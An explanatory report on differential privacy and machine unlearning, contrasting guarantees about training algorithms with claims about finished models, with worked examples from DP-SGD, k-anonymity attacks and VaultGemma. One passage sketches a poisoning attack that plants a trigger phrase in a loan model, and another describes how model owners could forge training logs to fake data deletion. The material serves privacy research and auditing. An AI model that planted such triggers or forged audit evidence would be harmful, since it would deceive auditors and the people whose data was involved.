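# Guarantees about training algorithms versus guarantees about trained models

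## Differential privacy and the difference between a training algorithm and a trained model

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it at a cryptography conference in 2006, at first under the name "indistinguishability". They had in mind statistical databases, such as those of a hospital or a census office that wants to publish totals and averages without exposing individuals. The journal version of their paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), names the US Census Bureau's OnTheMap tool as the first large public use of a variant of the idea. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) later introduced the method for training neural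 networks now called DP-SGD.

A developer who trains a model with differential privacy can quote a number, ε (epsilon), for the strength of the protection. That number describes the training procedure, but the developer releases a single trained model, which other people then use or attack. This report is about the difference between guarantees about the procedure and guarantees about the model, first in privacy and then in AI safety.

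### Training as a random draw

Here, a training algorithm is the whole procedure that takes a dataset and returns a model, including how it samples examples, the noise it adds and the choice of its settings. The procedure involves random choices. Even ordinary neural network training starts from random weights (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same dataset normally end with different weights.

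Mathematically, the training algorithm M therefore maps each dataset D to a probability distribution M(D) over the models it might return. A training run is one execution of the algorithm, and the trained model is one draw from M(D). After the run, the weights are fixed numbers. A chatbot built on them may still pick its words at random, but that randomness arises when people use the model and is not part of the definition that follows.

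### Randomized response

A simple example of a differentially private algorithm is a survey technique that the social scientist Stanley Warner published in 1965 for questions people would rather not answer honestly. *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a post by the blogger Ted, explains it with a question about illegal drug use in the past week. Each respondent flips a coin in private and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

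A drug user then answers "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who took no drugs answers "yes" with probability 1/4. A user is therefore three times as likely as a non-user to answer "yes", and a non-user is three times as likely as a user to answer "no". The privacy guarantee is this factor of 3, which differential privacy expresses on a logarithmic scale as e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.10.

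The factor also limits what an observer can conclude. Someone who thought it 50% likely that a respondent used drugs can move to 75% at most after seeing the answer. If they started at 10%, a "yes" brings them to 25%. The survey still yields a usable total, because the coins' effect on the average is known. In Ted's example, 400 of 1,000 people answer "yes". About 500 of the answers are random, and about 250 of those are "yes". That leaves about 150 "yes" answers among about 500 honest ones, or 30%.

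Changing the odds of a truthful answer changes ε. If each person tells the truth with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1), the ratio is exactly e^ε. *Differential Privacy I*, lecture notes by Smith, one of the four inventors of differential privacy, uses a die. People tell the truth when it lands on 1 to 4, which gives a ratio of 2 and an ε of about 0.69. Stronger protection reduces accuracy. When ε is small, halving it requires roughly four times as many respondents to keep the same error.

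The guarantee for one answer also holds for the whole sheet of answers. Each person flips their own coins, so the probability of any particular sheet is a product with one factor per person. If one person's true status changes and everyone else's stays the same, only that person's factor changes, so the sheet's probability also changes by at most a factor of 3. The sheet corresponds to the trained model because it is one random output computed from everybody's data.

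### The definition

The general statement covers any randomized algorithm. An algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in the data of one unit, so a stated ε is incomplete without specifying the unit and how the datasets may differ. In the experiments by Abadi and colleagues, the unit is a single labelled image. If one person contributed fifty images, the stated ε covers each image separately, and the protection for the person as a whole is much weaker (with δ = 0, the bound grows to 50ε). Abadi and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by adding or removing a unit, while Smith defines them by replacing one unit with another. A replacement amounts to one removal plus one addition, so an algorithm with a given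 ε under the first convention may have up to 2ε under the second.

S can be any set of outputs. For a language model, it could be all the weight settings with which the model completes "Alice's phone number is" correctly. For a medical study, it could be all the results that would lead an insurer to turn a given person down. Nissim, Wood and colleagues (2015) work through the insurance case in *Differential Privacy*, an introduction for social scientists. If John has a 5% chance of refusal when the study leaves out his data, then at ε = 0.01 his chance with his data included is at most 5.05%. At the ε of the coin-flip survey, the ceiling would be 15%. At ε = 8, e^ε is almost 3,000 and the inequality puts no useful ceiling on John's risk. Because D and D′ can trade places, including John's data also cannot make an outcome less likely by more than a factor of e^ε.

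*Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) added the term δ (delta), an allowance for rare outcomes in which the factor e^ε fails. An extreme case, close to one that Dwork and colleagues discuss, is an algorithm that publishes each person's record in full with probability δ and otherwise publishes nothing. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0, but with n people in the dataset it exposes δn of them on average, so δ should be far below 1/n. Abadi and colleagues used δ = 10⁻⁵ on a dataset of 60,000 images, which is only slightly below 1/n, about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. With the same δ and n, the algorithm that publishes records at random would expose 0.6 records on average. DP-SGD does not fail this way, but the definition alone would not rule out such a failure.

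Dwork explains in *The Promise of Differential Privacy* that the probabilities in the inequality come only from the algorithm's random choices, or "coin flips". The two datasets are fixed, and the definition contains no assumption about how likely any dataset is. The survey uses real coin flips, while in training the randomness comes from the starting weights, the choice of examples and the noise.

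### How DP-SGD works

Most neural networks are trained with a form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program takes a small group of training examples. For each example, it computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase the model's error on that example fastest. It then averages these gradients and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. Repeating this step thousands of times produces a trained network.

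Abadi and colleagues limit each example's influence inside the training loop, where they can calculate it. They decided against running this procedure unchanged and adding noise to the final weights because nobody has a useful, tight description of how those weights depend on a single example. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

1. **Sample.** The program includes each of the N examples in the current group independently, with probability q = L/N, where L is the intended group size.
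2. **Clip.** It computes a separate gradient for each example in the group. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed bound C, it shrinks the gradient to length C. Shorter gradients stay as they are. With C = 4, a gradient of length 10 becomes 0.4 times its former self.
3. **Add noise.** It sums the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. Since no example can shift the sum by more than C, the noise scale σ is the ratio of the noise to the largest possible effect of one example.
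4. **Average and move.** It divides the noisy sum by L and moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.
5. **Add up the privacy cost.** A routine called the privacy accountant keeps a running total over all the steps.
6. **Release.** After the last step the program outputs the final weights, together with ε and δ for the whole procedure.

In one of their settings for recognising handwritten digits, the third and fourth steps used C = 4 for each layer, σ = 4 and L = 600. After averaging, one example could move a layer's gradient by at most 4/600, or about 0.007, while the noise on each coordinate had a standard deviation of about 0.027.

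The accounting in step 5 relies on a rule for adding up privacy losses. If one algorithm satisfies ε₁-differential privacy and the next satisfies ε₂-differential privacy, the two together satisfy (ε₁ + ε₂)-differential privacy, even when the second depends on the outcome of the first. *Differential Privacy II* (Smith, 2023) describes ε as a budget shared among an algorithm's steps, and analyses a clustering algorithm as if it published every intermediate result. The analysis of DP-SGD does the same, so the total ε covers all the noisy gradients, although the developer releases only the final weights. Withholding the gradients cannot weaken the guarantee, nor can any later computation on the weights that does not use the private data again (post-processing).

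Plain addition overstates the total ε of thousands of small steps. Abadi and colleagues developed a tighter method, the moments accountant, which tracks the privacy loss. This is the logarithm of how much likelier a given output is with an example in the dataset than without it, and it is random because the noise is random. For one step, with C as the unit of length, the calculation uses two bell curves of standard deviation σ, one centred on 0 and the other on 1. Without the example, the noisy result follows the first curve. With it, the result follows the first curve with probability 1 − q and the second with probability q. The accountant computes the logarithms of certain averages (the moments) of the privacy loss, adds them up over all the steps, and converts the sum into an ε for the chosen δ.

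With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general theorem then available gave ε = 9.34 after 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data, here 100 steps), while the moments accountant gave ε = 1.26. After 400 epochs, the figures were 24.22 and 2.55. Under the moments accountant, four times as much training roughly doubles ε because the bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. The training algorithm was the same in both calculations, and only the proof had improved. A reported ε is therefore a proven upper limit, and the true dependence on one example may be smaller.

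The proof assumes that each example enters a group independently, as in step 1. Abadi and colleagues note that software usually shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal groups because this is faster, so the theorem covers an algorithm similar but not identical to the one people usually run. The choice of settings also counts as part of the training algorithm, because a developer who trains ten models on the private data with different learning rates and keeps the best has used the data ten times. The total privacy loss should include this search.

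### Claims about the algorithm, the run and the model

The results on handwritten digits can illustrate three sorts of claim that people easily run together.

*DP-SGD with these settings is (2, 10⁻⁵)-differentially private with respect to one image.* This is a procedure-level guarantee, a claim about the algorithm. Smith writes that "differential privacy is a condition on the algorithm". A mathematician can check the claim from the algorithm's description and the proof, without training a model. The claim covers every model that the algorithm could return.

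A report might say that a particular training run drew its noise with σ = 4 and stopped before its privacy loss reached ε = 2. The evidence for this claim is the code, the logs, and the word of the people who ran it. The code that Abadi and colleagues printed checks the running total of privacy loss against a preset limit during training. If a bug had set the noise to zero, the claim about the run would be false even though the theorem about the algorithm would still be true.

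"These weights classify 95% of the 10,000 test images correctly" is a claim about one trained model. Anyone with the weights and the images can check it in minutes without knowing how the weights were produced. Such a claim is a model-level guarantee when it is a promise about how fixed weights behave.

Published results often report a property of the algorithm and a property of the model in the same sentence. Abadi and colleagues report 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy at ε = 0.5, 2 and 8, against 98.3% for a comparable network without privacy protection. Each accuracy figure describes one set of trained weights, so a second run with fresh random numbers would probably give a slightly different figure. The ε would be the same, because it describes the training algorithm and covers all the weights it might have produced.

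The common phrase "a differentially private model" is similar shorthand. Strictly, it means that the training algorithm is differentially private and that a run of it produced the model. Whether someone could reconstruct a particular training image from the model's weights is a further question about the model itself.

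## Why privacy cannot be read off a finished model

An examination of a model's weights can establish its accuracy but, however thorough, not its ε. The argument has three steps:

1. Differential privacy compares two probability distributions over models, and a finished model is a single draw from one of them.
2. A private training algorithm and a non-private one can return the same model.
3. A test that examines only the model must then give the same verdict in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

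The first step restates the definition, and the third follows from the second. Ted's *Why differential privacy is awesome* also concludes that nobody can tell from an output alone whether it satisfies differential privacy, because that depends on the process that generated it. Only the second step still needs to be shown, and very small programs are enough for that.

### The same output from different procedures

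A program that ignores its input and always prints "Alice has diabetes" satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0, the strongest value possible, because its output is the same for every dataset. This holds even if Alice does have diabetes. A second program looks up Alice's record and prints whether she has the disease. If her record changes from diabetic to not diabetic, the probability that this program prints "Alice has diabetes" drops from 1 to 0, which no finite ε allows unless δ is 1. When Alice is diabetic, both programs print the same sentence, so the sentence alone doesn't show which program is private.

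The first program is private even though it announces Alice's illness, because the sentence did not come from the dataset and Alice would gain nothing by withdrawing her record. Differential privacy limits what her participation adds, which here is nothing. But if the programmer read Alice's file and typed in the result, the full procedure runs from the file through the programmer to the printout, and it is not private. We cannot tell which of these happened even from the program's source code, since the code is itself a finished output.

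Programs with ε = 0 are also useless for learning about the data. The PhD thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains that changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so a program that treats all neighbouring datasets identically treats every dataset identically. Any useful procedure therefore leaks some information and has an ε above zero.

Suppose that 412 of the 1,000 people in a dataset have green eyes. One program prints the exact percentage, 41.2%. Another adds random noise to the count before dividing by 1,000. The noise is a whole number drawn from a two-sided geometric distribution, in which each step away from zero divides the probability by e^ε, and this makes the program ε-differentially private. At ε = ln 3, the value for the coin-flip survey, the noise is 0 with probability 1/2, and +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, so the noisy program also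 prints 41.2% half the time.

An attacker who knows everyone's eye colour except Bob's has counted 411 people with green eyes among the other 999. If the exact program printed 41.2%, Bob certainly has green eyes. If the noisy program printed it, the true count could be 412 with no noise or 411 with a noise of +1, and the first is three times as likely as the second. As in the survey, an attacker who started out 50% sure that Bob has green eyes can become at most 75% sure. How much the same printed number reveals about Bob therefore depends on which program printed it.

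A developer could run DP-SGD a thousand times and release the model that does best on Alice's record. Each of the thousand models is an ordinary output of DP-SGD, so nobody could tell from the released weights that they were selected this way. But the selection is part of the procedure, just as a search for good settings is, so the ε for a single run no longer covers the whole procedure.

### Why k-anonymity failed

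Earlier privacy definitions applied to the published data, where an inspector could check them. The best known, k-anonymity, divides the columns of a table into a sensitive one, such as a diagnosis, and others that an outsider might already know, such as age and postal code. A table is k-anonymous if every row agrees with at least k − 1 other rows on all the columns an outsider might know. Publishers achieve this by making entries less specific, for example by changing the postal code 13012 to 130** and an age of 28 to "under 30".

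Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, describe two hospitals in one city that each publish a k-anonymous table of patient records. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in postal code 13012 and recently visited both hospitals. In the first table, which is 4-anonymous, Alice matches four rows: one with AIDS, one with heart disease and two with viral infections. In the second, which is 6-anonymous, she matches six rows, whose diagnoses are AIDS, flu, tuberculosis and cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns her diagnosis even though each table is k-anonymous on its own.

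The hospital tables are invented, but Ganta and colleagues also tried the attack on two real census databases. From each they drew two samples with 5,000 people in common, anonymized the samples separately and treated occupation as the sensitive column. At k = 5, intersecting the groups revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in one database and about 60% in the other. In the second database, the attack left at most four possible occupations for about 95% of the shared people. It also leaked considerable information under two stricter rules. ℓ-diversity requires varied sensitive values within each group, and t-closeness requires each group's values to resemble those of the whole table.

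Ganta and colleagues do not call this a flaw in the schemes, whose designers had not planned for independent releases. But a hospital cannot control what other hospitals publish, and a property of one table does not limit what someone can learn by combining that table with another. If each hospital used differential privacy, the combined release would still have a guarantee, with an ε equal to the sum of the separate ε values.

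Defining privacy as a property of the procedure rather than the output is not enough by itself. Ganta and colleagues point out that protection fails completely if the definition drops the multiplicative factor e^ε and only caps the total difference between the two distributions. This cap is the same as setting ε = 0 and allowing some δ, and the algorithm that publishes records at random also satisfies it.

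### Forged training records and machine unlearning

Researchers met the same problem in machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular examples from a trained model. Much of the demand comes from privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data deleted. Exact unlearning means discarding the model and retraining without the examples, which takes a lot of compute for large networks. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. A common test of its success was whether the new weights were close to weights that retraining could have produced.

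Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed that a model owner can pass the closeness test by doing nothing. In the simplest case, two people have identical records in the dataset and one asks for deletion. Training could have reached the current weights by using the other person's copy every time, so under this test the model has already forgotten the record.

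Each step of SGD uses the average gradient over a group of examples, called a minibatch. Let μ be the average gradient over the data's population, σ² the variance of a single example's gradient and b the size of the minibatch. By Chebyshev's inequality, the minibatch's gradient is t or more away from μ with probability at most σ²/(bt²). With σ = 1 and t = 0.1, this bound is 10% for a minibatch of 1,000 and 1% for one of 10,000. Two minibatches whose gradients are both within t of μ have gradients within 2t of each other. A large minibatch without a given record can therefore usually replace one that contains it, even if no other record is identical to the missing one.

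Thudi and colleagues call this substitution forging. Suppose the owner logs the minibatch used at each training step and the resulting weights. A checker recomputes the steps and accepts the log if the results match within a small tolerance, which is needed because hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run. To fake a deletion, the owner replaces every minibatch that contains the record with one that does not and leaves the logged weights unchanged. The log then describes training without the record but ends at exactly the same model.

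They tried this on a small network for recognising handwritten digits. For each training step that used a chosen image, their program drew many random minibatches without it and kept the one whose update came closest to the original. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the remaining error in the weights was about 10⁻⁶ in each of 100 trials. Larger minibatches reduced the error sharply. Swapping individual images afterwards helped only slightly. Drawing the replacements from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, still kept the error below 10⁻⁴.

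These were individual steps in a small network, and Thudi and colleagues present them as initial results that a stricter checker might defeat. They conclude more broadly that unlearning is "only well-defined at the algorithmic level". A model's owner cannot prove a deletion by showing the final weights, and can only claim to have run a particular procedure and support that claim with evidence that outsiders can audit. Thudi and colleagues compare this with Dwork and colleagues' decision to define privacy as a property of algorithms.

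### Whether forging works in practice

Later work challenged the claim that an owner could easily fool a checker. In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta and colleagues (2023) gave conditions that a checker can test on the logged weights. When the conditions hold, they prove that no other set of samples could have produced a given step. They held at the checkpoints the paper sampled. Baluta and colleagues allow no error in the recomputation, reasoning that the same software and hardware, started from the same random numbers, should reproduce a run exactly.

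Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, consider this too strict when the original hardware is unavailable, so they measured how much honest recomputation varies. For a similar digit network, repeating a training step changed the weights by about 10⁻⁸ on the same GPU and about 10⁻⁷ on a different GPU model. When existing forging methods had to replace a whole minibatch, their errors were at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and about 100 times in a third, coarser format. In the coarser format, the gap sometimes vanished when only one example in a hundred needed replacing.

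A checker still has to choose the tolerance well. In one comparison by Suliman and colleagues, recomputing an honest log on a different processor gave a difference of 10⁻⁶, so a checker using a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ would have rejected an honest owner. They also studied forging with no error, which is impossible in a fully connected network with minibatches of one. With larger minibatches, infinitely many alternatives can have the same gradient, but these may contain pixel values that no real image could have. Nobody has an efficient way to find valid alternatives, and Suliman and colleagues conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible.

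Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, reach a similar result for the data points whose gradient matches a target within a given tolerance. The volume of this set shrinks towards zero as the tolerance does, so a forger would need unusual data that statistical tests could pick out. This does not contradict Thudi and colleagues, because their theorem fixes the tolerance and lets the minibatch grow.

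These results make a forged log easier to catch, but privacy still cannot be judged from the finished model alone, because the checks need the intermediate weights and the minibatches. The checks also do not catch swapping one of the two identical records for the other, since both give exactly the same gradient.

### Newer definitions of unlearning

Recent definitions of unlearning mostly depend on the procedure that produces the model. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026), the goal is an algorithm whose output distribution is close to that of retraining without the deleted records. Closeness is measured by the same inequality with ε and δ, applied in both directions to the unlearned and the retrained model. Testing whether unlearning succeeded therefore requires estimating the distance between two distributions, as *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points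 out. By this standard, a model that has unlearned a photograph may still classify it correctly, because a model that never saw the photograph might do so too.

A developer can train a language model to refuse questions about a person without removing the influence of that person's data. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning" for language models, stresses this distinction. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining as the de facto gold standard but, judging by its title, favors a focus on what models output. Controlling outputs is a reasonable goal that testers can examine on fixed weights, but it doesn't give the person who asked for deletion the same guarantee as removing their data's influence.

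Even perfect retraining can harm people who stay in the dataset. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with medians. Suppose five people are aged 30, 34, 41, 52 and 60, and a service publishes the median, 41. The 60-year-old asks for deletion, and the service correctly recomputes the median of the remaining four, taking the lower of the two middle values. It then publishes 34, the exact age of someone still in the dataset.

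Cohen and colleagues also construct a task that a differentially private algorithm can solve as long as nobody deletes anything. If the service retrains perfectly after each deletion, an attacker who controls a small number of records can reconstruct almost all the others by deleting their own one at a time. As with the two hospitals, the leak comes from the combination of releases. Cohen and colleagues propose a definition that requires deletions to reveal nothing about the remaining data beyond what the first model and the deleted values already reveal.

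### When a model recites a record

Even when a leak seems plain from a model's output, identifying it as a leak depends on an assumption about training. If someone types "Bob's insurance number is" and a model outputs Bob's nine-digit number, an observer who concludes that the model leaked it is probably right. But that conclusion assumes that the number would hardly ever appear if Bob's record had been missing from the training data.

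If Bob's number is nine random digits, a model trained without his record has about a one-in-a-billion chance of reciting it. If the developer claims ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the chance with his record can be at most e² × 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁵, or about one in 100,000. So if the model recites the number, either something very unlikely happened or the claim is false. Recitation is strong evidence against a privacy claim, and it is strongest for rare information. A model that names the capital of France would have done so without any particular person's data.

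The calculation assumes that Bob's number appears in only one record and that the tester chose Bob in advance. If the number appears in fifty records and the guarantee covers one record at a time, the claim is consistent with almost any result. If the tester tries all 60,000 records, the claimed δ allows an occasional recitation, so a single success is weak evidence against the claim.

Membership inference is only a guess about whether an example was in the training data, so it is easier to dispute. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a model's owner could dispute such a guess with a forged training log that omits the example, although measurements by Suliman and colleagues suggest that a careful checker would often detect the forgery.

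Failing to extract data from a model does not prove that its training algorithm is private. Consider an algorithm that flips a coin and publishes the entire dataset on heads and a blank page on tails. The blank page contains nothing to extract, but the algorithm cannot satisfy differential privacy with any δ below 1/2. Whether extraction succeeds also depends on what the attacker already knows. The exact average of 41.2% reveals Bob's eye colour to someone who knows the other 999 people's, but almost nothing about it to a stranger.

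Suliman and colleagues make the same point about developers who run DP-SGD with a very large ε because it stops existing attacks, though it gives no protection against stronger ones. For the same reason, a privacy audit, which often plants examples in the training data and tries to detect them, can establish a lower bound on ε but not an upper bound.

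## What it means to hold for every dataset and every attacker

A privacy audit tests particular attacks on particular datasets. Differential privacy is a stronger requirement because one value of ε, fixed in advance, must satisfy the inequality for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of outputs.

### Every pair of datasets

The inequality has to hold for every possible dataset, including the developer's real one. Suppose a program prints the full record of anyone with a certain very rare disease and nothing else. In a dataset of 1,000 people with one such patient, an attacker guessing whether a given person took part can do no better than chance for 999 of them, but is always right about the patient. The attacker's average success is 50.05%, which a tester could easily mistake for chance. The program violates differential privacy because removing the patient cuts the probability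 of printing the record from 1 to 0. It does so even if the developer's dataset contains no such patient, since some possible dataset does. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) cites evidence of the same problem in language models, where average scores on membership tests can hide leakage from a few records.

Because ε does not depend on the data, the developer can publish it safely. A figure that covered only the people in the dataset could itself leak information about them. For the program above, it would be zero if the dataset had no rare patient and infinite if it had one.

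Dwork also points out that when δ = 0, an output that is impossible on one dataset must be impossible on every other, since changing one record at a time can turn any dataset into any other. This rules out releasing even one randomly chosen raw record, because a dataset without that record could never have produced it.

### Every set of outputs, and so every attacker

An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's data went into a model needs a rule that maps each possible model to yes or no. The rule might check whether the model's error on Alice's record is suspiciously low, or it might use a method that hasn't been invented yet and would take a century to run. The models that any such rule maps to yes form a set S, and the inequality already covers that set.

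The inequality also limits attackers who have background knowledge. An attacker who knows every record except Alice's has narrowed the possibilities to two datasets, D and D′, and the inequality applies to exactly that pair. Someone who knows less has to average over many such pairs, each of which satisfies it. Nissim and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, following the cryptographic principle that a system is not secure if it relies on keeping its workings secret. A developer who uses DP-SGD can therefore publish the code, the clipping bound and the noise scale. The random numbers from the run must stay secret, because anyone who had them could subtract the noise.

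### What an attacker can achieve at a given ε

A statistician would describe the attacker's task as a hypothesis test. The attacker sees a model and must decide whether it came from training without Alice's record (D) or with it (D′). The false-positive rate is the probability of a yes when her record was absent, Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the true-positive rate is the probability of a yes when it was present, Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Since D and D′ can trade places in the definition,

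true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker with a 5% false-positive rate detects Alice's presence at most 2.718 × 5% = 13.6% of the time. An attacker who ignored the model and said yes at random 5% of the time would detect it 5% of the time.

At ε = 8, this formula gives more than 100%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the models that lead to a no gives another limit, which for δ = 0 is

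true-positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate).

At ε = 8 and a false-positive rate of 5%, that comes to 99.97%.

The coin-flip survey's limit on an observer's beliefs also applies here. When δ = 0, seeing the model multiplies the observer's odds that Alice's record was in the data by at most e^ε, so at ε = 1 a belief of 50% rises to at most 73.1%. The table shows both readings for several values of ε, with δ = 0.

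| ε | Highest true-positive rate at 5% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% | Starting from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 52.5% | 1.1% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 73.1% | 2.7% | 0.00027% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 88.1% | 6.9% | 0.00074% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 60.0% | 0.015% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 96.8% | 0.30% |

These ceilings concern whether Alice's record was present. If the attacker already knows that it was and wants to learn which of two diagnoses it contains, a guarantee for adding or removing one record allows a privacy loss of up to 2ε. At ε = 1, this raises the ceiling from 73% to 88%.

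### What a large ε still promises

As a rule of thumb, Nissim and colleagues suggest an ε between about 1/1000 and 1. Researchers often use larger values for neural networks, such as the 8 in one of Abadi and colleagues' experiments. For a question with two equally likely answers, ε = 8 puts almost no limit on how accurately an attacker can guess.

The last column of the table shows that at ε = 8, the chance that a model outputs Bob's nine-digit insurance number is still at most about three in a million, plus δ. So ε = 8 protects a long random secret that appears in one record, but it gives Bob almost no protection against an insurer who wants to know whether he was in a dataset of cancer patients.

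The proven bound may also be far above the real leakage. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) reports a highest measured ε of 0.131 in audits of an algorithm with a claimed ε of 1. Most people's privacy loss may also be well below the worst case. But an audit gives only a lower bound, so the true ε in that experiment could be anywhere from 0.131 to 1. If the claimed ε were 8, a similarly low measurement would still leave almost any attack the auditors had not tried possible. A developer who cites such a measurement is relying on test results, and the guarantee adds little to them except for secrets like Bob's number.

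### Groups of records and poisoned examples

The guarantee for one record extends to several. Start with a dataset D₀ and add five records one at a time to get D₁, D₂ and so on up to D₅. Each step joins two neighbouring datasets, so with δ = 0,

Pr[M(D₅) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D₄) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D₃) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(5ε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

For k records, the factor is e^(kε). Five records at ε = 1 give e⁵, or about 148, the same factor as one record at ε = 5. The allowance δ also grows, because each one-record change adds its own δ and the remaining changes multiply it. For five records at ε = 1, it reaches about 86δ.

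Nissim and colleagues conclude that the protection is meaningful for groups of up to about 1/ε people and almost gone for groups of 10/ε. They describe this as a design choice, since analysts need to discover trends in moderately sized groups.

Group privacy also limits what someone can do by tampering with the training data. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds a few crafted examples, for instance to make a loan model approve any application that contains a certain phrase. Let S be the set of models with this flaw, and suppose that training on clean data produces one with probability one in a million. If the attacker adds five examples, and ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability is at most about 148 in a million. This bound holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm and everyone else's data when choosing the examples, because the inequality holds for every dataset.

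With δ = 10⁻⁵, the allowance of 86δ adds about 860 in a million, which is more than the factor of 148 contributes. At ε = 8 and δ = 0, a single poisoned example raises the ceiling to about 0.3%, and two leave no useful ceiling. The calculation also requires the probability that clean training produces the flaw, which differential privacy does not provide.

### Facts about a whole population

The guarantee limits only the risk added by including a person's data, so a study's findings can still harm that person. Dwork's example is Mary, a smoker whose insurance premium rises because a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Her premium would have risen whether or not she took part.

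Nissim and colleagues work through a similar case with numbers. Gertrude has a $100,000 life insurance policy and pays $1,000 a year, because her insurer estimates her risk of dying within the year at 1%. A study then finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes. The insurer knows that she drinks coffee, so it raises its estimate to 2% and charges her $2,000, although she was not in the study. If she had taken part and the researchers had published their results with ε = 0.01, the estimate could have risen to at most 2.02%, and the premium to $2,020. The guarantee limits the extra $20 that could result from her participation, but not the $1,000 increase that results from the study's finding.

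The upper bounds on an attacker's belief hold if the attacker wants to know only whether Alice took part, or already knows everyone else's data. An attacker who knows little about the others may learn a lot about Alice's health from the trend in other people's records, even when ε is tiny.

### The unit of privacy in VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion weights, trained with DP-SGD from the start. The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, describes the model as the largest open model trained this way at its release, and no larger one seems to have followed by late 2026.

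The guarantee covers individual sequences, which don't necessarily correspond to people or documents. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate unit. If a page fills one sequence and appears seven times, the group calculation gives a factor of e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Someone whose home address appears on forty web pages has even less protection. δ is also less strict than it looks. The training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or roughly n = 13 billion sequences, so δ is about 1/n rather than far below it.

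In *VaultGemma*, the blog post announcing the model of the same name, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially cannot supply a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally supply one that appears in many. The training algorithm does not distinguish a widely repeated phone number from the name of a capital city. They write that protecting each user, rather than each sequence, would be better where the data map clearly to users, which text from the open web does not.

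To test the effect of repetition, Noor and colleagues planted 800 secrets, all email addresses or phone numbers, in data for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted four finished models with the text that came before each secret and checked whether the secret appeared in the reply. With ordinary training, they extracted at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times from Llama 3.2 1B. With clipping but no noise, extraction reached that level only at 50 repetitions. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, they extracted nothing from any of the four models, even at 50 repetitions.

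If the guarantee covered one training example at a time, as is usual for DP-SGD, the proven factor for fifty copies is e²⁵⁰, which is too large to rule anything out. The encouraging result therefore depends on the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, in which the attacker could query the model but not inspect its weights.

Google also tested extraction by sampling about a million training sequences, giving VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checking whether the model continued with the next 50. It detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some text. Zero successes in a million attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to three in a million. If the sample was representative, nearly 40,000 of the 13 billion sequences could still be vulnerable to this attack. The theorem covers all 13 billion sequences and every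 possible prompt, though only up to a factor of e² and the allowance δ.

This protection lowers accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3 1B and 6% for a GPT-2 model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, VaultGemma scored 39%, Gemma 3 1B 61% and GPT-2 48%. The technical report concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

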